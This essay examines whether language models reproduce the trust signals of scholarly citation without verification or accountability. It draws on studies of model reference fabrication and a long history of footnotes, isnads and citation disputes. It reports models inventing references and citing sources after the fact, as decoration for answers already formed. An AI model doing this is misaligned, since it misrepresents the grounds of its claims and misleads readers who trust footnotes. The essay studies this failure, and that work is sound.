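# Whether language models learn the form of scholarship without its accountability

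## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A citation is a short reference that shows readers where a statement comes from. It can appear in a footnote, in brackets or in a list at the end of a text. Scholars, judges, encyclopedia writers and policy analysts use them. In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, Radu and Rocher (2026) call meticulous citation a marker of serious scholarship. They argue that, besides giving credit, it places a claim within existing research and lets other people scrutinise it.

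Citations, reference lists and the even, hedged prose of expert reports also affect readers who never look anything up. Each is a trust signal, a visible feature of a text that leads readers to believe it. Editors respond to such signals too. Martin Paul Eve, a literary scholar, wrote in December 2025 that footnotes "have become symbols of scholarly work". He admitted that one of the first checks on a manuscript at the journal *Orbit* is whether it has an adequate system of references, and that this often serves as an initial screen.

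Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce text with all of these features at almost no cost. The argument for worrying about this has four premises.

Premise 1: A citation certifies a claim because someone can check it and someone pays if it fails.

Premise 2: Training teaches language models the form of citation.

Premise 3: Training does not by itself teach or reward checking.

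Premise 4: Readers take the form as evidence of the checking.

Conclusion: Language models can issue trust signals without the practices behind them.

The conclusion is only that when a model writes a citation, the citation's appearance is weak evidence that it is good. It may still be good. Only premises 2 and 3 concern machines, but the argument also needs premise 1, because otherwise there would be nothing to lose, and premise 4, because otherwise the imitation would mislead no one.

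### Checking a claim and answering for it

Premise 1 involves both verification and accountability, which are different. Verification means opening a source and checking that it exists and contains what the text cites it for. One person can do this alone in an afternoon, without knowing the text's author. Accountability is a social arrangement in which an identifiable party must defend or correct a claim and suffers consequences if it fails.

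A fuller definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to establish whether the European Union had the accountability deficits that critics alleged, but found the word too vague to use. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and defend what it did, the forum may question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may then face good or bad consequences. Some scholars thought that reporting, justifying and debating were enough, but Bovens argued that without possible consequences an actor is only providing information. These consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and need not actually occur.

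The definition applies fairly well to scholarship. The author of an article is the actor, editors and fellow specialists are the forum, and the consequences range from a printed correction to a ruined reputation. Bovens also holds that transparency alone is not accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Working links make a page easy to verify, but they may not show who is answerable when one leads to the wrong source. An author is also still answerable for a footnote that nobody has checked. Radu and Rocher conclude that language models are not authors and cannot bear accountability, so researchers who use generated text must remain responsible for every claim in it.

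### What a language model is

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token, a word or part of a word, is to follow a given text. To write, it selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, whenever a prediction is wrong. Engineers do not write rules of grammar or facts about the world into the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on enough 19th-century romantic poetry, which can then produce new material in a similar style. Footnotes and bibliographies also have a style, which is more regular than that of poetry.

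Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Most companies do not disclose what their collection contains, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published theirs in *Olmo 3*. It holds 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and 13.6 per cent from 83.8 million academic documents. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the planned mix for another model, in which academic papers, along with a few legal documents and patents, make up 16.69 per cent of the first stage. Scholarly apparatus is therefore not rare in the training data of these models.

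Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions. Developers show the model sample answers to imitate, then reward some of its own answers over others. Sometimes the reward reflects what human judges prefer. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the result, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

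A trained language model contains no library catalogue. Unless someone connects it to outside documents, it generates any reference from its weights, token by token, like the rest of its prose. Retrieval gives the model documents found by search, which it can read before or while it answers. Even then, it may generate the reference from scratch instead of copying it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) notes that a model connected to a database may still fabricate or corrupt bibliographic data while it processes the search results.

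### Four questions to ask of any citation

"Is this citation any good?" is too coarse a question, for human writers as much as for machines. It breaks down into four.

| Question | Term | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | If it does not, the citation is a fabricated reference | A catalogue, or the journal's own contents page |
| Does the reference describe it correctly? | Bibliographic accuracy: the right authors, title, venue, year and identifier | Comparison with the work's title page |
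| Does the work bear out the claim? | Support; a real work cited for something it does not say is a quotation error | Reading the work |
| Did the writer use it in reaching the claim? | Faithful attribution | Knowledge of how the writer worked |

The sentence and footnote in this example are invented, including the authors, article and journal. A report on crime contains the sentence "Towns that kept their street lamps on all night saw burglaries fall by a fifth." The footnote reads: R. Dunmore and T. Wray, "Street Lighting and Burglary in Forty Towns", *Journal of Municipal Safety* 12 (2014), pp. 201–219.

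A reader looks up volume 12. If the article isn't there, the reference is fabricated and there is nothing more to check. If the article is there, but the volume came out in 2011 and Wray is listed first, the work exists and the reference misdescribes it. This is mostly a nuisance, since the reader still found the article. She corrects the note and reads the article. Dunmore and Wray had surveyed residents, whose *fear* of burglary fell by a fifth, while burglaries themselves hardly changed. The reference is now correct, but the sentence citing it still misstates what the article found.

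If the article did report a fall of a fifth in burglaries, the citation would pass the first three tests. The attribution would still be unfaithful if the report's writer had taken the figure from a half-remembered radio programme, written the sentence, and only then searched for a respectable source to cite. Reading the article would not reveal this.

Although the article backs the sentence, this does harm by misleading readers about the writer's method. If the article had found no change, a writer who had worked from it would have written something different, whereas the writer who relied on the radio programme would probably have kept searching for an article that agreed.

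Models fail at each of these points. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, when asked for biomedical references without web search, the best model fabricated 10.2 per cent of its responses and the worst 98.4 per cent. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 per cent of their responses and got every evaluated bibliographic field right in 31.8 per cent. About a third of their responses were therefore neither fabricated nor fully correct, so counting only fabrications would understate the problem.

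Faithful attribution is much harder to measure. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines models that answer from retrieved documents, a set-up usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). On its definition, a citation is faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a question about the capital of Germany. A model that already has "Berlin" in its weights can write the answer, then find a document that agrees and cite it, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is identical to that of a model that learned the answer from the document. The paper's definition makes support part of faithfulness, but treating the two separately has the advantage of allowing for a writer who honestly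 relied on a source and misread it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a model's citation can be only loosely tied to its answer. They gave a small model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available. The added words do not say whom Ledger plays, so a careful reader would have had no reason to switch.

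Citations followed the planted words for 14.0 and 14.8 per cent of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1 per cent on a third, and 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported post-rationalization in up to 57 per cent of citations, using a far larger model, but did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan added that control. In one version of the test, with raw rates of 79 to 90 per cent, they found that the model cited the passage about as often without the planted words. The lower figures are safer to rely on, though they come from a model much smaller than those in commercial products.

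### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 would fail if checking and penalties had never done much to make citations reliable. If scholars seldom opened one another's sources and suffered nothing for their mistakes, the footnote was an empty form before any machine produced one. Eve leans some way towards this view. He argues that the core problem is whether people read what they cite, and he was "bewildered and horrified" at how many said that they need not. His complaint does not refute the premise, because an occasional check with a heavy penalty can keep writers honest even if most notes go unchecked. But it does mean that the premise must be tested against evidence of how scholars behave.

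Premise 2 would fail if models could not write a well-formed reference, or if their skill at it owed nothing to training. Developers differ in whether they keep references in training data. In *olmOCR*, Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) present the tool that converted the academic PDFs behind Olmo 3 into plain text. They trained it on some 260,000 pages transcribed by another model, which was instructed to remove headers and footers "but keep references and footnotes". A prompt for cleaning web text in *Programming Every Example* (2024) instead asks for references to be removed, along with copyright notices and navigation links. If a model trained only on text without any references still cited fluently, that would be strong evidence against the premise. Removing only the list at the end of an article is a weaker test, since the citations in the running text remain. Models' output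 is better evidence than the way their training data was prepared, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes their invented references as correctly formatted, suited to their context and "nearly indistinguishable from legitimate citations without independent verification".

A direct test of premise 3 is to train a model only to get answers right and see whether its citations become more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared their small model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it in this way. Two agents' citation faithfulness stayed within a couple of percentage points of the original model's, and the third's was slightly lower. The comparison would almost certainly have detected an improvement of about seven points, but it might have missed a smaller one. All the models worked from the same five passages, so the result does not cover what the agents do when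 they choose their own sources.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect trouble here, arguing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. They propose changing the scoring. A developer who did so, or who rewarded accurate citation directly, would not refute premise 3, which concerns what training does *by itself*, but the conclusion might no longer apply to that developer's model.

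*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes the far stronger claim that a language model has no internal means of telling a true continuation from a false one, and that more data and larger models only make it more convincing. The paper calls the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausibility takes the place of evaluation. There is some evidence against this claim, and the four-premise argument does not depend on it. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, two models declined a substantial share of requests on the ground that they could not supply reliable details. Such abstention suggests that a model can sometimes detect that it lacks grounds for a reference, unless the two were refusing indiscriminately.

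Premise 4 is about readers, so facts about training can't settle it. It would be false if footnotes didn't make people more likely to believe an answer, if people routinely opened the sources before making up their minds, or if they had learned to discount footnotes in text they knew was machine-written.

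## How notes and named sources came to certify claims

Whether checking and penalties made citations reliable varies from one historical practice to another. It depends on what form the citation took, who could check it, and what happened to people caught citing falsely. Footnotes came fairly late. In the eighth and ninth centuries, Muslim scholars developed one of the most demanding systems, which certified claims by naming people.

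### Chains of named transmitters

A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Scholars came to expect each hadith to come with an isnad, a list of the people who had passed it on. In one such chain, a teacher in Medina heard the report from Nafi, who heard it from Ibn Umar, who heard it from the Prophet. Ibn Sirin, a scholar of Basra who died in 728, recalled that nobody had asked for these chains until civil war divided the community. After that, people wanted to know who the informants were and which side they had taken.

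A chain of transmitters is no harder to invent than the saying it supports. Partisans forged hadiths to help their cause, storytellers to hold a crowd, and some pious men to encourage good behaviour. Later writers reported that Ibn Abi al-Awja, whom the governor of Kufa executed in about 772, had boasted of making up 4,000 hadiths.

Critics responded by investigating the transmitters. They compiled biographical dictionaries that recorded when each man lived, where he travelled, who taught him and how accurate his colleagues thought him. They also compared what several pupils of one teacher reported, and distrusted a pupil whose versions nobody else confirmed. The eleventh-century scholar al-Khatib al-Baghdadi preserved a story about a man who came to the Syrian city of Homs and recited hadiths from Khalid ibn Ma'dan, a respected local figure. A listener asked when and where he had met Khalid.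 The visitor said they had met in the year 108 of the Muslim calendar, on campaign in Armenia. The listener told him to fear God and stop lying, because Khalid had died in 104 and had never fought in Armenia.

Only specialists could do this kind of checking, but they did a great deal of it. When critics listed a man as a liar, scholars discarded everything else he had transmitted. But a forger who knew the dictionaries could still attach a false saying to an impeccable chain. Joseph Schacht, a historian of Islamic law, argued in 1950 that jurists had extended many chains backwards until they reached the Prophet. Later historians, including Harald Motzki, found evidence that some of the material is older than Schacht believed. The dispute is still open, but on either view the critics understood that a chain of names proved nothing until someone had checked the people named.

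### Church historians, a forger and a history without notes

The fullest account of the European note is the historian Anthony Grafton's *The Footnote* (1997), which traces how historians documented their work from antiquity to the nineteenth century. Zedelmaier (2022), in *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of an Extraordinary Book*, still ranks it among the best studies of how history came to be written, but observes that hardly anyone has followed it up. The history of the note therefore depends heavily on Grafton's choice of cases, nearly all of them historians.

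The political historians of antiquity wrote as statesmen and generals addressing their peers, and did not set out their sources alongside the narrative. Church historians had more reason to set out their sources, because they were usually arguing with someone. Eusebius copied documents, mostly accurately, into his fourth-century history of the church. The practice was older than Christianity, and forgers had already used it. The *Letter of Aristeas*, a forged Jewish text of about the second century BCE, explains how the Hebrew Bible came to be translated into Greek and includes forged official memoranda between the king of Egypt and his librarian.

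According to Grafton, the twelfth-century theologian Peter Lombard provoked the first controversy over a wrong reference in a note. Lombard had cited St Jerome in the margin as the source for the story that the Salome of Mark's Gospel was a man, the third husband of St Anne. His pupil Herbert of Bosham insisted that the note was wrong, but tactfully blamed an ignorant scribe.

After the Reformation, Protestants and Catholics each needed to show that the other side had misrepresented the early church, and checking became organised work. The Protestant scholar Matthias Flacius Illyricus raised money for a team to write the *Magdeburg Centuries*, a vast history of the church. Seven students took notes, two graduates and a scribe used them to produce the text, and a group of "inspectors" checked every passage. Flacius's enemies, some of them fellow Protestants, accused him of pocketing the funds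 and cutting pages out of manuscripts.

The apparatus of scholarship could also exist without any of this work. In 1498 the Dominican friar Annius of Viterbo published 24 supposedly ancient texts by authors such as the Babylonian priest Berosus, along with his own commentary. The texts and commentary supported one another through cross-references, but Annius had forged the most attractive histories himself. Even so, the collection remained a standard work for more than a century, partly because it gave northern European royal families the Trojan ancestors they wanted. Grafton points out that this was the first historical narrative by a modern writer to support its assertions with a separate commentary.

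Almost exactly a hundred years later, the English Catholic Richard White of Basingstoke built his history of Britain on the same texts. His first book has 20 pages of narrative, followed by 38 endnotes that fill almost a hundred pages. White knew that reputable scholars had called the texts forgeries, but he made no serious attempt to answer them and just pointed to how many people disagreed with them. A reader who followed his notes would have found real books containing the passages he cited, but the books were worthless as evidence about ancient Britain.

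Jacques-Auguste de Thou, a French lawyer who wrote a huge Latin history of his own times, printed no notes, apparently because he thought they would spoil the classical look of the page. But when the first part appeared, he sent copies to scholars across Europe and asked for corrections. The botanist Charles de l'Escluse wrote that de Thou had underrated the naturalist Guillaume Rondelet, with whom de l'Escluse had worked for more than two years. Others corrected names and dates. De Thou toned down some passages to placate Rome and King James, though Rome still put the book on its list of prohibited works in 1609. But he refused to accept the king's version of the death of Lord Darnley, James's father, because he had eyewitness reports that contradicted it.

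De Thou's book was therefore much better checked than White's, but showed far fewer signs of it. His correspondents and the scholars who visited his library knew how he worked. Everyone else had to take the checking on trust until 1733, when two editors printed the surviving letters with the text.

Some of de Thou's contemporaries saw that writers took a risk by printing their sources. Friends of the lawyer Étienne Pasquier complained that he constantly quoted old authors in his researches on France. Pasquier partly agreed. He wrote in 1596 that readers could believe a plain statement or not, as they liked, but that quoting a passage let a contrary reader reinterpret it and exposed the author to correction and even slander. He kept the quotations and translated the Latin ones so that more people could read them.

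### Witnesses on paper

A reader may be able to check a reference to a printed book in another library. Claims about a distant object or a rare machine need a different kind of support. The Jesuit Athanasius Kircher faced this problem with a stone found in China in 1625. Its inscription, in Chinese and Syriac, described an early Christian community there, and Protestant critics called it a Jesuit invention. Kircher, who was in Rome and had never seen the stone, published a facsimile, a word-by-word translation and a letter signed by a missionary and two Chinese associates. He described the two associates as eyewitnesses who had copied the text from the original.

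Robert Boyle, the English natural philosopher, had a similar difficulty with his air pump. It was expensive, it leaked, and hardly anyone else owned one. In his *New Experiments* of 1660 he described each trial at great length, including those that failed, and printed a detailed engraving of the machine. He also named witnesses, such as the mathematicians John Wallis and Christopher Wren. The historian Steven Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance* (1984), calls the result virtual witnessing. Readers can picture the scene almost as if they had been present, so they are less inclined to demand a demonstration or repeat the trial.

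Boyle also explained why he wrote "perhaps" and "it seems" so often. He said he wanted to keep what he had observed apart from the causes he proposed for it. This is an early example of deliberately measured prose serving as a sign of trustworthiness, because readers could see from his wording which statements he was prepared to stand behind.

Only a few people checked Boyle's claims. The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens built his own pump and reported an effect that Boyle's circle doubted until they produced it in London in 1663. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected that the supposedly public experiments took place before a select company, and that the pump leaked too much to prove anything. But most readers had only the text, and a detailed report of an experiment that never happened would have looked much the same to them. Boyle protected them by naming witnesses who could contradict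 him.

### Bayle and the rules of the historical note

The philosopher René Descartes dismissed the study of the past as mere opinion, and others doubted that anyone could know the past at all. In an earlier article, *The Footnote from De Thou to Ranke* (1994), Grafton suggests that scholars devised the modern footnote in the seventeenth century partly to answer such doubts. It let them tell a story in the text and explain below it how they knew.

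Pierre Bayle's *Historical and Critical Dictionary* of 1697 took this further than any earlier book. Bayle, a French Protestant living in Rotterdam, had first planned a dictionary of the mistakes in other reference works. The published book consisted largely of notes, and notes on those notes, in which he compared what different authors had said and argued about which was right. His rival Jean Le Clerc, quoted in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s notice of *The Footnote* (1998), said that an annotator should assert nothing without proving it or citing a good author, and should identify the passage clearly enough for a reader to find it easily.

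Le Clerc's rule combines two of the tests that apply to a citation today, accurate description and support. Bayle's citations did not always pass them, even in the book with the best claim to have established the modern note. The critic Frank Kermode, reviewing Grafton's book in the London Review of Books, says that Bayle cited sources he had not read and left out bibliographical details, though Grafton thinks Bayle's influence made other people's references more exact.

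### Gibbon answers Davis

Edward Gibbon published the first volume of his *History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* in 1776, with its notes at the back. The philosopher David Hume, who admired the work, complained to the publisher they shared that he kept turning to the end and finding only the name of an authority. He wanted such references at the foot of the page or in the margin, and Gibbon moved them. Hume himself had learned to supply references only after Horace Walpole and others criticised his *History of England* for lacking them.

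Gibbon's fifteenth and sixteenth chapters, which gave an ironic account of the early Christians, enraged the devout. Most of his opponents defended the church, but Henry Edwards Davis, a young graduate of Balliol College, Oxford, criticized Gibbon's notes. Gibbon wrote in his memoirs that Davis attacked "not the faith, but the good faith, of the historian".

In his *Examination* of 1778, Davis accused Gibbon of piling up authorities who disagreed with one another, quoting selectively to hide inconvenient facts, relying on modern scholars he did not cite, and plagiarizing. He also objected to the form of the references. Gibbon sometimes gave only an author's name or a book, leaving the reader to guess at the passage. Davis thought Gibbon did this deliberately to conceal quotation errors, calling it "a good artifice to escape detection", since a reader who could not find the passage could not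 compare it with Gibbon's version.

Gibbon replied in 1779 with *A Vindication of Some Passages in the Fifteenth and Sixteenth Chapters*. He showed his social contempt for Davis by inviting him to call at his house "any afternoon when I am not at home", when a servant would show him the library and the books Gibbon had used. But he also answered in detail. He counted 383 notes to the two chapters and pointed out that they contained hundreds of precise references. He said he had acknowledged the evidence he took from earlier scholars. He then went through the individual accusations and showed that most rested on Davis's mistakes. Davis had looked up passages in editions with different page numbers, or did not know the works well enough to recognise what Gibbon was citing.

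Gibbon conceded that his notes did not fully explain how he had chosen and combined his sources, and that he had needed to "soften" many of them before they would agree well enough to make a coherent story. Even with a perfect set of references, a reader could confirm that each source existed and said roughly what Gibbon reported, and still not know how much disagreement he had smoothed away.

This was accountability in Bovens's sense, with the reading public as the forum and Gibbon's reputation at stake. Neither man argued that a serious history could do without notes, or that it was acceptable for notes to misrepresent their sources. Grafton takes this as evidence that footnotes were already standard before Gibbon used them. The notes also let Davis do more than call Gibbon impious or biased, because he could name a passage and say that it was not in the book Gibbon cited.

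The case is less clear as an example of punishment. Davis published a reply that Grafton calls "not very effective", and later readers remember him mainly as Gibbon's victim. But Gibbon noted drily in his memoirs that the affair had earned Davis a royal pension. Davis's complaint about vague references was also not absurd. *Chapter and Verse* (Lusinchi, 2026) repeats another scholar's judgment that Gibbon's references were complete, down to volume and page, but Grafton finds them frustratingly uninformative for a modern reader.

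### Ranke and the notes added afterwards

Leopold von Ranke, the German historian whom generations of professionals regarded as their founder, made his name by criticizing how earlier historians used their sources. In an appendix to his first book, published in 1824, he examined Francesco Guicciardini, the standard authority on the Italian wars of the early sixteenth century. Ranke argued that Guicciardini had copied from other historians even for events of his own adult life, made mistakes about treaties, and printed speeches that no independent source confirmed. The Genevan historian Sismondi had cited Guicciardini on page after page. Sismondi's notes were real and traceable, but Ranke thought them nearly useless because Sismondi had never asked which of his authorities had first-hand knowledge.

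Ranke's own notes were open to doubt. He told his publisher that he disliked notes but that a beginner needed them to "earn confidence". Grafton examined the surviving manuscript and found that Ranke had written the whole text first and added the references later, and that some of these still lack page numbers. In old age he gave his secretaries hints and left them to find the references. Sometimes the reference did not exist, and one secretary recalled that Ranke was very hard to convince of this.

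Notes added after the text is written can still be faithful. Ranke filled notebooks with long summaries of his sources before he wrote, so when he added notes he was often looking for a passage he had already read. But adding notes afterwards leaves room for error. In 1828 a rival, Heinrich Leo, reported many places where Ranke's text did not match the source named in the note. Ranke replied that the evidence was always in one of the works he had cited, though not necessarily in the passage he had pointed to. He said he cited for people "who want to find". This was a weak defence, and Leo answered it easily by advising Ranke to drop the notes and simply list his sources for each section.

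Grafton calls this the worst public embarrassment of Ranke's career. Ranke still became the most admired historian in Europe. His work had other strengths, and Leo's better points were easy to dismiss because Leo was so obviously hostile.

### References become uniform

For most of this period, authors cited their sources however they liked. Lusinchi gives the examples of Montaigne, who quoted Cicero without saying where the words came from, and Marx, who usually gave the author, title, city and year, but never the publisher. As late as 1965, a sociologist who searched for explicit rules on citation found very few.

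Lusinchi's attempt to check a note by the sociologist Robert Merton shows how a correct reference can look wrong. In a 1938 article, Merton wrote that the economist Sir Josiah Stamp had proposed a moratorium on invention and discovery, and he cited a speech to the British Association in Aberdeen on 6 September 1934. Lusinchi found no such speech in the Association's report for that year. The 1933 report contained a similar address, given in Leicester, so Merton seemed to have confused the two meetings. Then a *New York Times* story of 7 September 1934 turned up, describing a speech by Stamp in Aberdeen the day before, which showed that Merton's reference was right.

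Merton's claim that Stamp proposed a moratorium on discovery is doubtful. Stamp wrote in 1937 that he had never suggested one, and the *Times* headline referred only to a "curb". Merton had probably relied on press reports, and a fuller reference would have made that clear.

Uniform rules arrived gradually during the twentieth century. The *Chicago Manual of Style*, first published in 1906, began largely as a guide for printers. By the early 1980s it had dropped its section for printers and was written for authors and editors. Journals issued their own detailed instructions. Many now require a digital object identifier, a permanent code that links a reference to the work online, and software formats references automatically. Lusinchi suggests several causes, including growing numbers of researchers and journals and greater awareness of fraud, but offers them only as musings.

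These changes made checking much easier. Someone following Merton's note today would expect to reach the source in seconds. They also made references easier to imitate. A modern reference has fixed slots for author, title, journal, volume and page, and anyone who has seen a few dozen can fill them plausibly. Software will format an invented article as neatly as a real one. The rules mostly enforce form, and an editor who asks for a missing page number may not have read the page.

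### Notes as credentials

Grafton doubts that notes prove the claims in the text. No historian can cite all the evidence, and everyone who uses an archive selects from it. Only the few readers who have worked through the same material can judge a set of notes with any confidence. For everyone else, he argues, notes serve as credentials in a society where people depend on experts they have never met. He compares them to the diplomas on a dentist's wall, which show that the dentist is good enough to consult but not that any particular operation will succeed.

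This qualifies premise 1 without refuting it, because a few people likely to check may be enough. In the historical cases, these people often had a grudge. Davis wanted to discredit an enemy of the church, and Leo resented a rival's promotion. In the 1980s Henry Turner, a historian of German business, found serious errors in the archival references of a book by David Abraham, a younger scholar who blamed businessmen for much of the Nazis' rise. Critics called Abraham a forger. Grafton, a former colleague of Abraham's, thinks the charge absurd and blames the errors on poor German and poor note-taking. Abraham nevertheless left the profession and retrained as a lawyer. When Turner published his own book, historians who disliked its argument checked it, and more than one reported that he too had arranged documents to fit his thesis.

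Hostile readers are thorough, so they probably check the notes in a contested book closely. Notes in a dull book, or in one that flatters its readers, may never be checked, as Annius's long success suggests. The penalties for errors were also uneven. Abraham lost a career over his, while Ranke's did him little lasting harm.

Even a determined opponent could miss some faults. Grafton mentions the articles on German labour history by Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, which carried impressive archival notes. Ulbricht's collaborators had found the material after the text was written, to support a conclusion already reached. The attribution is therefore unfaithful, but the notes look just like those of a graduate student who spent years in the archive and formed a view from the material there.

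Eighteenth-century readers already knew that notes could bring prestige regardless of what they were attached to. In 1743 the German satirist Gottlieb Wilhelm Rabener published *Notes without a Text*, which consists entirely of footnotes. Its supposed author explains that he wants fame and fortune, and since scholars now win these by annotating other people's books, he has decided to write his notes without waiting for a text. The joke depends on readers having noticed that people admire annotation for its own sake, though it doesn't show how many real notes were empty.

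Kermode recalls that the literary scholar Geoffrey Tillotson once printed a footnote admitting that he had lost the reference. Kermode suspected that some scholars would have made one up, "reasonably confident that nobody would check it".

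## Why citing badly was supposed to be costly

Kermode imagined a scholar who makes up a reference because nobody will check it, taking a small risk to save an afternoon in the library. What he stands to lose depends on what other people use citations for. Some sociologists regard a citation as a way of giving a colleague the credit they are owed, while others think it serves to make an argument harder to attack. A later account, borrowed from biology, focuses on the risk the scholar takes.

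### Paying a debt

Robert Merton argued in 1942 that scientists share a few basic norms. One of them, which he called "communism", holds that findings belong to the scientific community and that the discoverer's reward is recognition. Anyone who publishes an idea therefore risks seeing somebody else use it and take the credit.

Norman Kaplan (1965), in *The norms of citation behavior*, complained that sociologists knew little about the rules authors followed when acknowledging their debts to other work. He suggested that citation was a device for protecting claims to priority. Cozzens (1981), in *Taking the Measure of Science*, explains that if scientists agree to name an idea's originator whenever they use it, publishing becomes less risky, and each citation strengthens the author's sense of owing something to colleagues.

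People seldom state this rule, but they complain when someone breaks it. Cozzens found a dispute over credit among opiate receptor researchers, some of whom wrote to an under-cited colleague to acknowledge the achievement. Kaplan himself had doubts about how well the rule worked. Cozzens reports that Kaplan suspected authors cited themselves and their colleagues too often, and that he thought a passing mention gave too little credit to unpublished work the citing author was about to scoop.

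The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts tested the theory in 1986, in a study that Nicolaisen describes in *Citation Analysis*. They read 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew, and looked in each for signs of influence from earlier work. They estimated that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover these influences. The papers contained 216, or 30 per cent.

Defenders of citation counts reply that such omissions matter less across thousands of papers. That may be good enough for comparing journals, but it does not help a reader check whether a particular footnote is sound. The theory also barely addresses quotation errors. An author who credits a colleague but gets the finding wrong has, in a sense, given the acknowledgment owed, but has still misled the reader.

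### Winning an argument

In 1977 the sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued that scientists cite mainly to convince readers that their results are new, important and true. In a passage that Cozzens quotes, Gilbert wrote that authors may cite respected papers "in order to shine in their reflected glory", even when those papers have little to do with their own report.

In *Science in Action* (1987), Bruno Latour treats references as allies. His main example is an article by the Nobel laureate Andrew Schally, who believed he had identified a hormone controlling growth. The article was linked to 35 other papers, so anyone disputing it might have had to challenge all of those too. Latour claims that adding or removing references can turn fiction into fact, or the reverse.

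But references can also hurt the author who cites them. A determined reader may trace each one and find that it is wrong, irrelevant or there out of habit, and Latour says the result "may be disastrous for the author". The most dangerous references are to papers that contradict the author. In a late note, Schally cited a paper by Daniel Veber and colleagues (his reference 32), who had noticed that the supposed hormone resembled part of the haemoglobin molecule. He added that the significance of their observation "remains to be established". A later article cited the same paper as having shown that Schally's substance was only a contaminant, probably a bit of haemoglobin, though Latour remarks that Veber had not said exactly that either.

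Nicolaisen follows the information scientist Howard White in separating two of critics' charges against authors. One is that authors drop eminent names to gain credibility, and the evidence is mostly against it. Moed and Garfield compared articles with long and short reference lists in four scientific fields and found that authoritative works made up a smaller share of the short lists. If authors cited mainly to borrow authority, they should have kept those works when space was tight. White found that authors cited people at every level of reputation. He also looked for empty name-dropping in the persuasion theorists' own writings and found none.

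The other charge, that authors misrepresent what they cite, matters more for whether readers can rely on a footnote, but it has been tested less. Nicolaisen mentions a handful of studies of whether citing and cited works even concern the same subject, and their results conflict. Finding that two works share a subject would also be much weaker than finding that the cited work supports the claim.

Cozzens sees citation as both reward and rhetoric, since a scientist writing a paper gives credit and tries to persuade at the same time. She also noticed that authors mostly cited Kaplan's article as a critique of citation analysis, which was not its main point. She later gave rhetoric priority over reward. In *Theories of Citation?*, Leydesdorff (1998) still found no complete theory.

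### References that an article could do without

In 1975 Michael Moravcsik, a physicist, and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified 706 references by function. The references came from 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics published in *Physical Review* between 1968 and 1972. Their scheme, which Cronin (1984) describes in *The Role and Significance of Citations in Scientific Communication*, had four pairs of labels. One pair separated "organic" references, which the article needed, from "perfunctory" ones, which acknowledged earlier work but contributed nothing to the new article. They judged 41 per cent to be perfunctory and found that authors disputed the cited work in 14 per cent of cases.

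These percentages depend heavily on the classification scheme. Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra replied in the same year with six categories that did not overlap, and classed only 20 per cent of the references in 43 physics articles as perfunctory. Other researchers asked authors about their own references. Engineers told Cano that 26 per cent of theirs were nonessential, and in Prabha's study of business administration, authors considered less than a third of the works they had cited essential.

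Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers at the University of Iowa why they had included about 900 references. About 70 per cent had more than one motive. Persuasion was the most common motive and giving credit the least common. This seems to support Gilbert, but White pointed out that the respondents almost certainly took "persuasiveness" to mean building a case, which honest authors also do. Nicolaisen objects more generally that people are often partly unaware of why they cited one work and not another. More recently, Tahamtan and Bornmann reviewed 41 studies from 2006 to 2018 in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) and concluded that authors cite papers for very different scientific and non-scientific reasons.

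A perfunctory reference may be correct, but the argument doesn't depend on it, so readers have little reason to look it up and will probably miss any mistake. If authors feared being caught in a mistake, they had less reason to worry about these references than about the ones their argument depended on.

### Why a threat can be believed

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle in 1975 to explain how animals can believe one another's signals. Weak animals would like to appear strong, so Zahavi argued that a display is reliable only if it is a handicap that weaker animals cannot bear. Rivals, for instance, usually settle a conflict by threatening each other instead of fighting. In his view, a threat is convincing because it leaves the threatening animal more open to attack, a risk that only a confident fighter will accept.

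A citation is a costly signal, which is informative because sending it falsely burdens the sender more than sending it truthfully. Mathematically minded biologists rejected the idea until Alan Grafen produced a working model in 1990, and some still dispute it. In Grafen's model, some signals can be dishonest, as long as receivers do better on average by believing the signal than by ignoring it.

Nicolaisen applies this to references. From a long list, critics can see both how much they would have to answer and where to attack. Authors who have represented their sources properly can take that risk. An editor, a referee or a specialist who knows the literature may catch those who haven't, and so may the people they cited, who are likely to notice when someone gets their work wrong.

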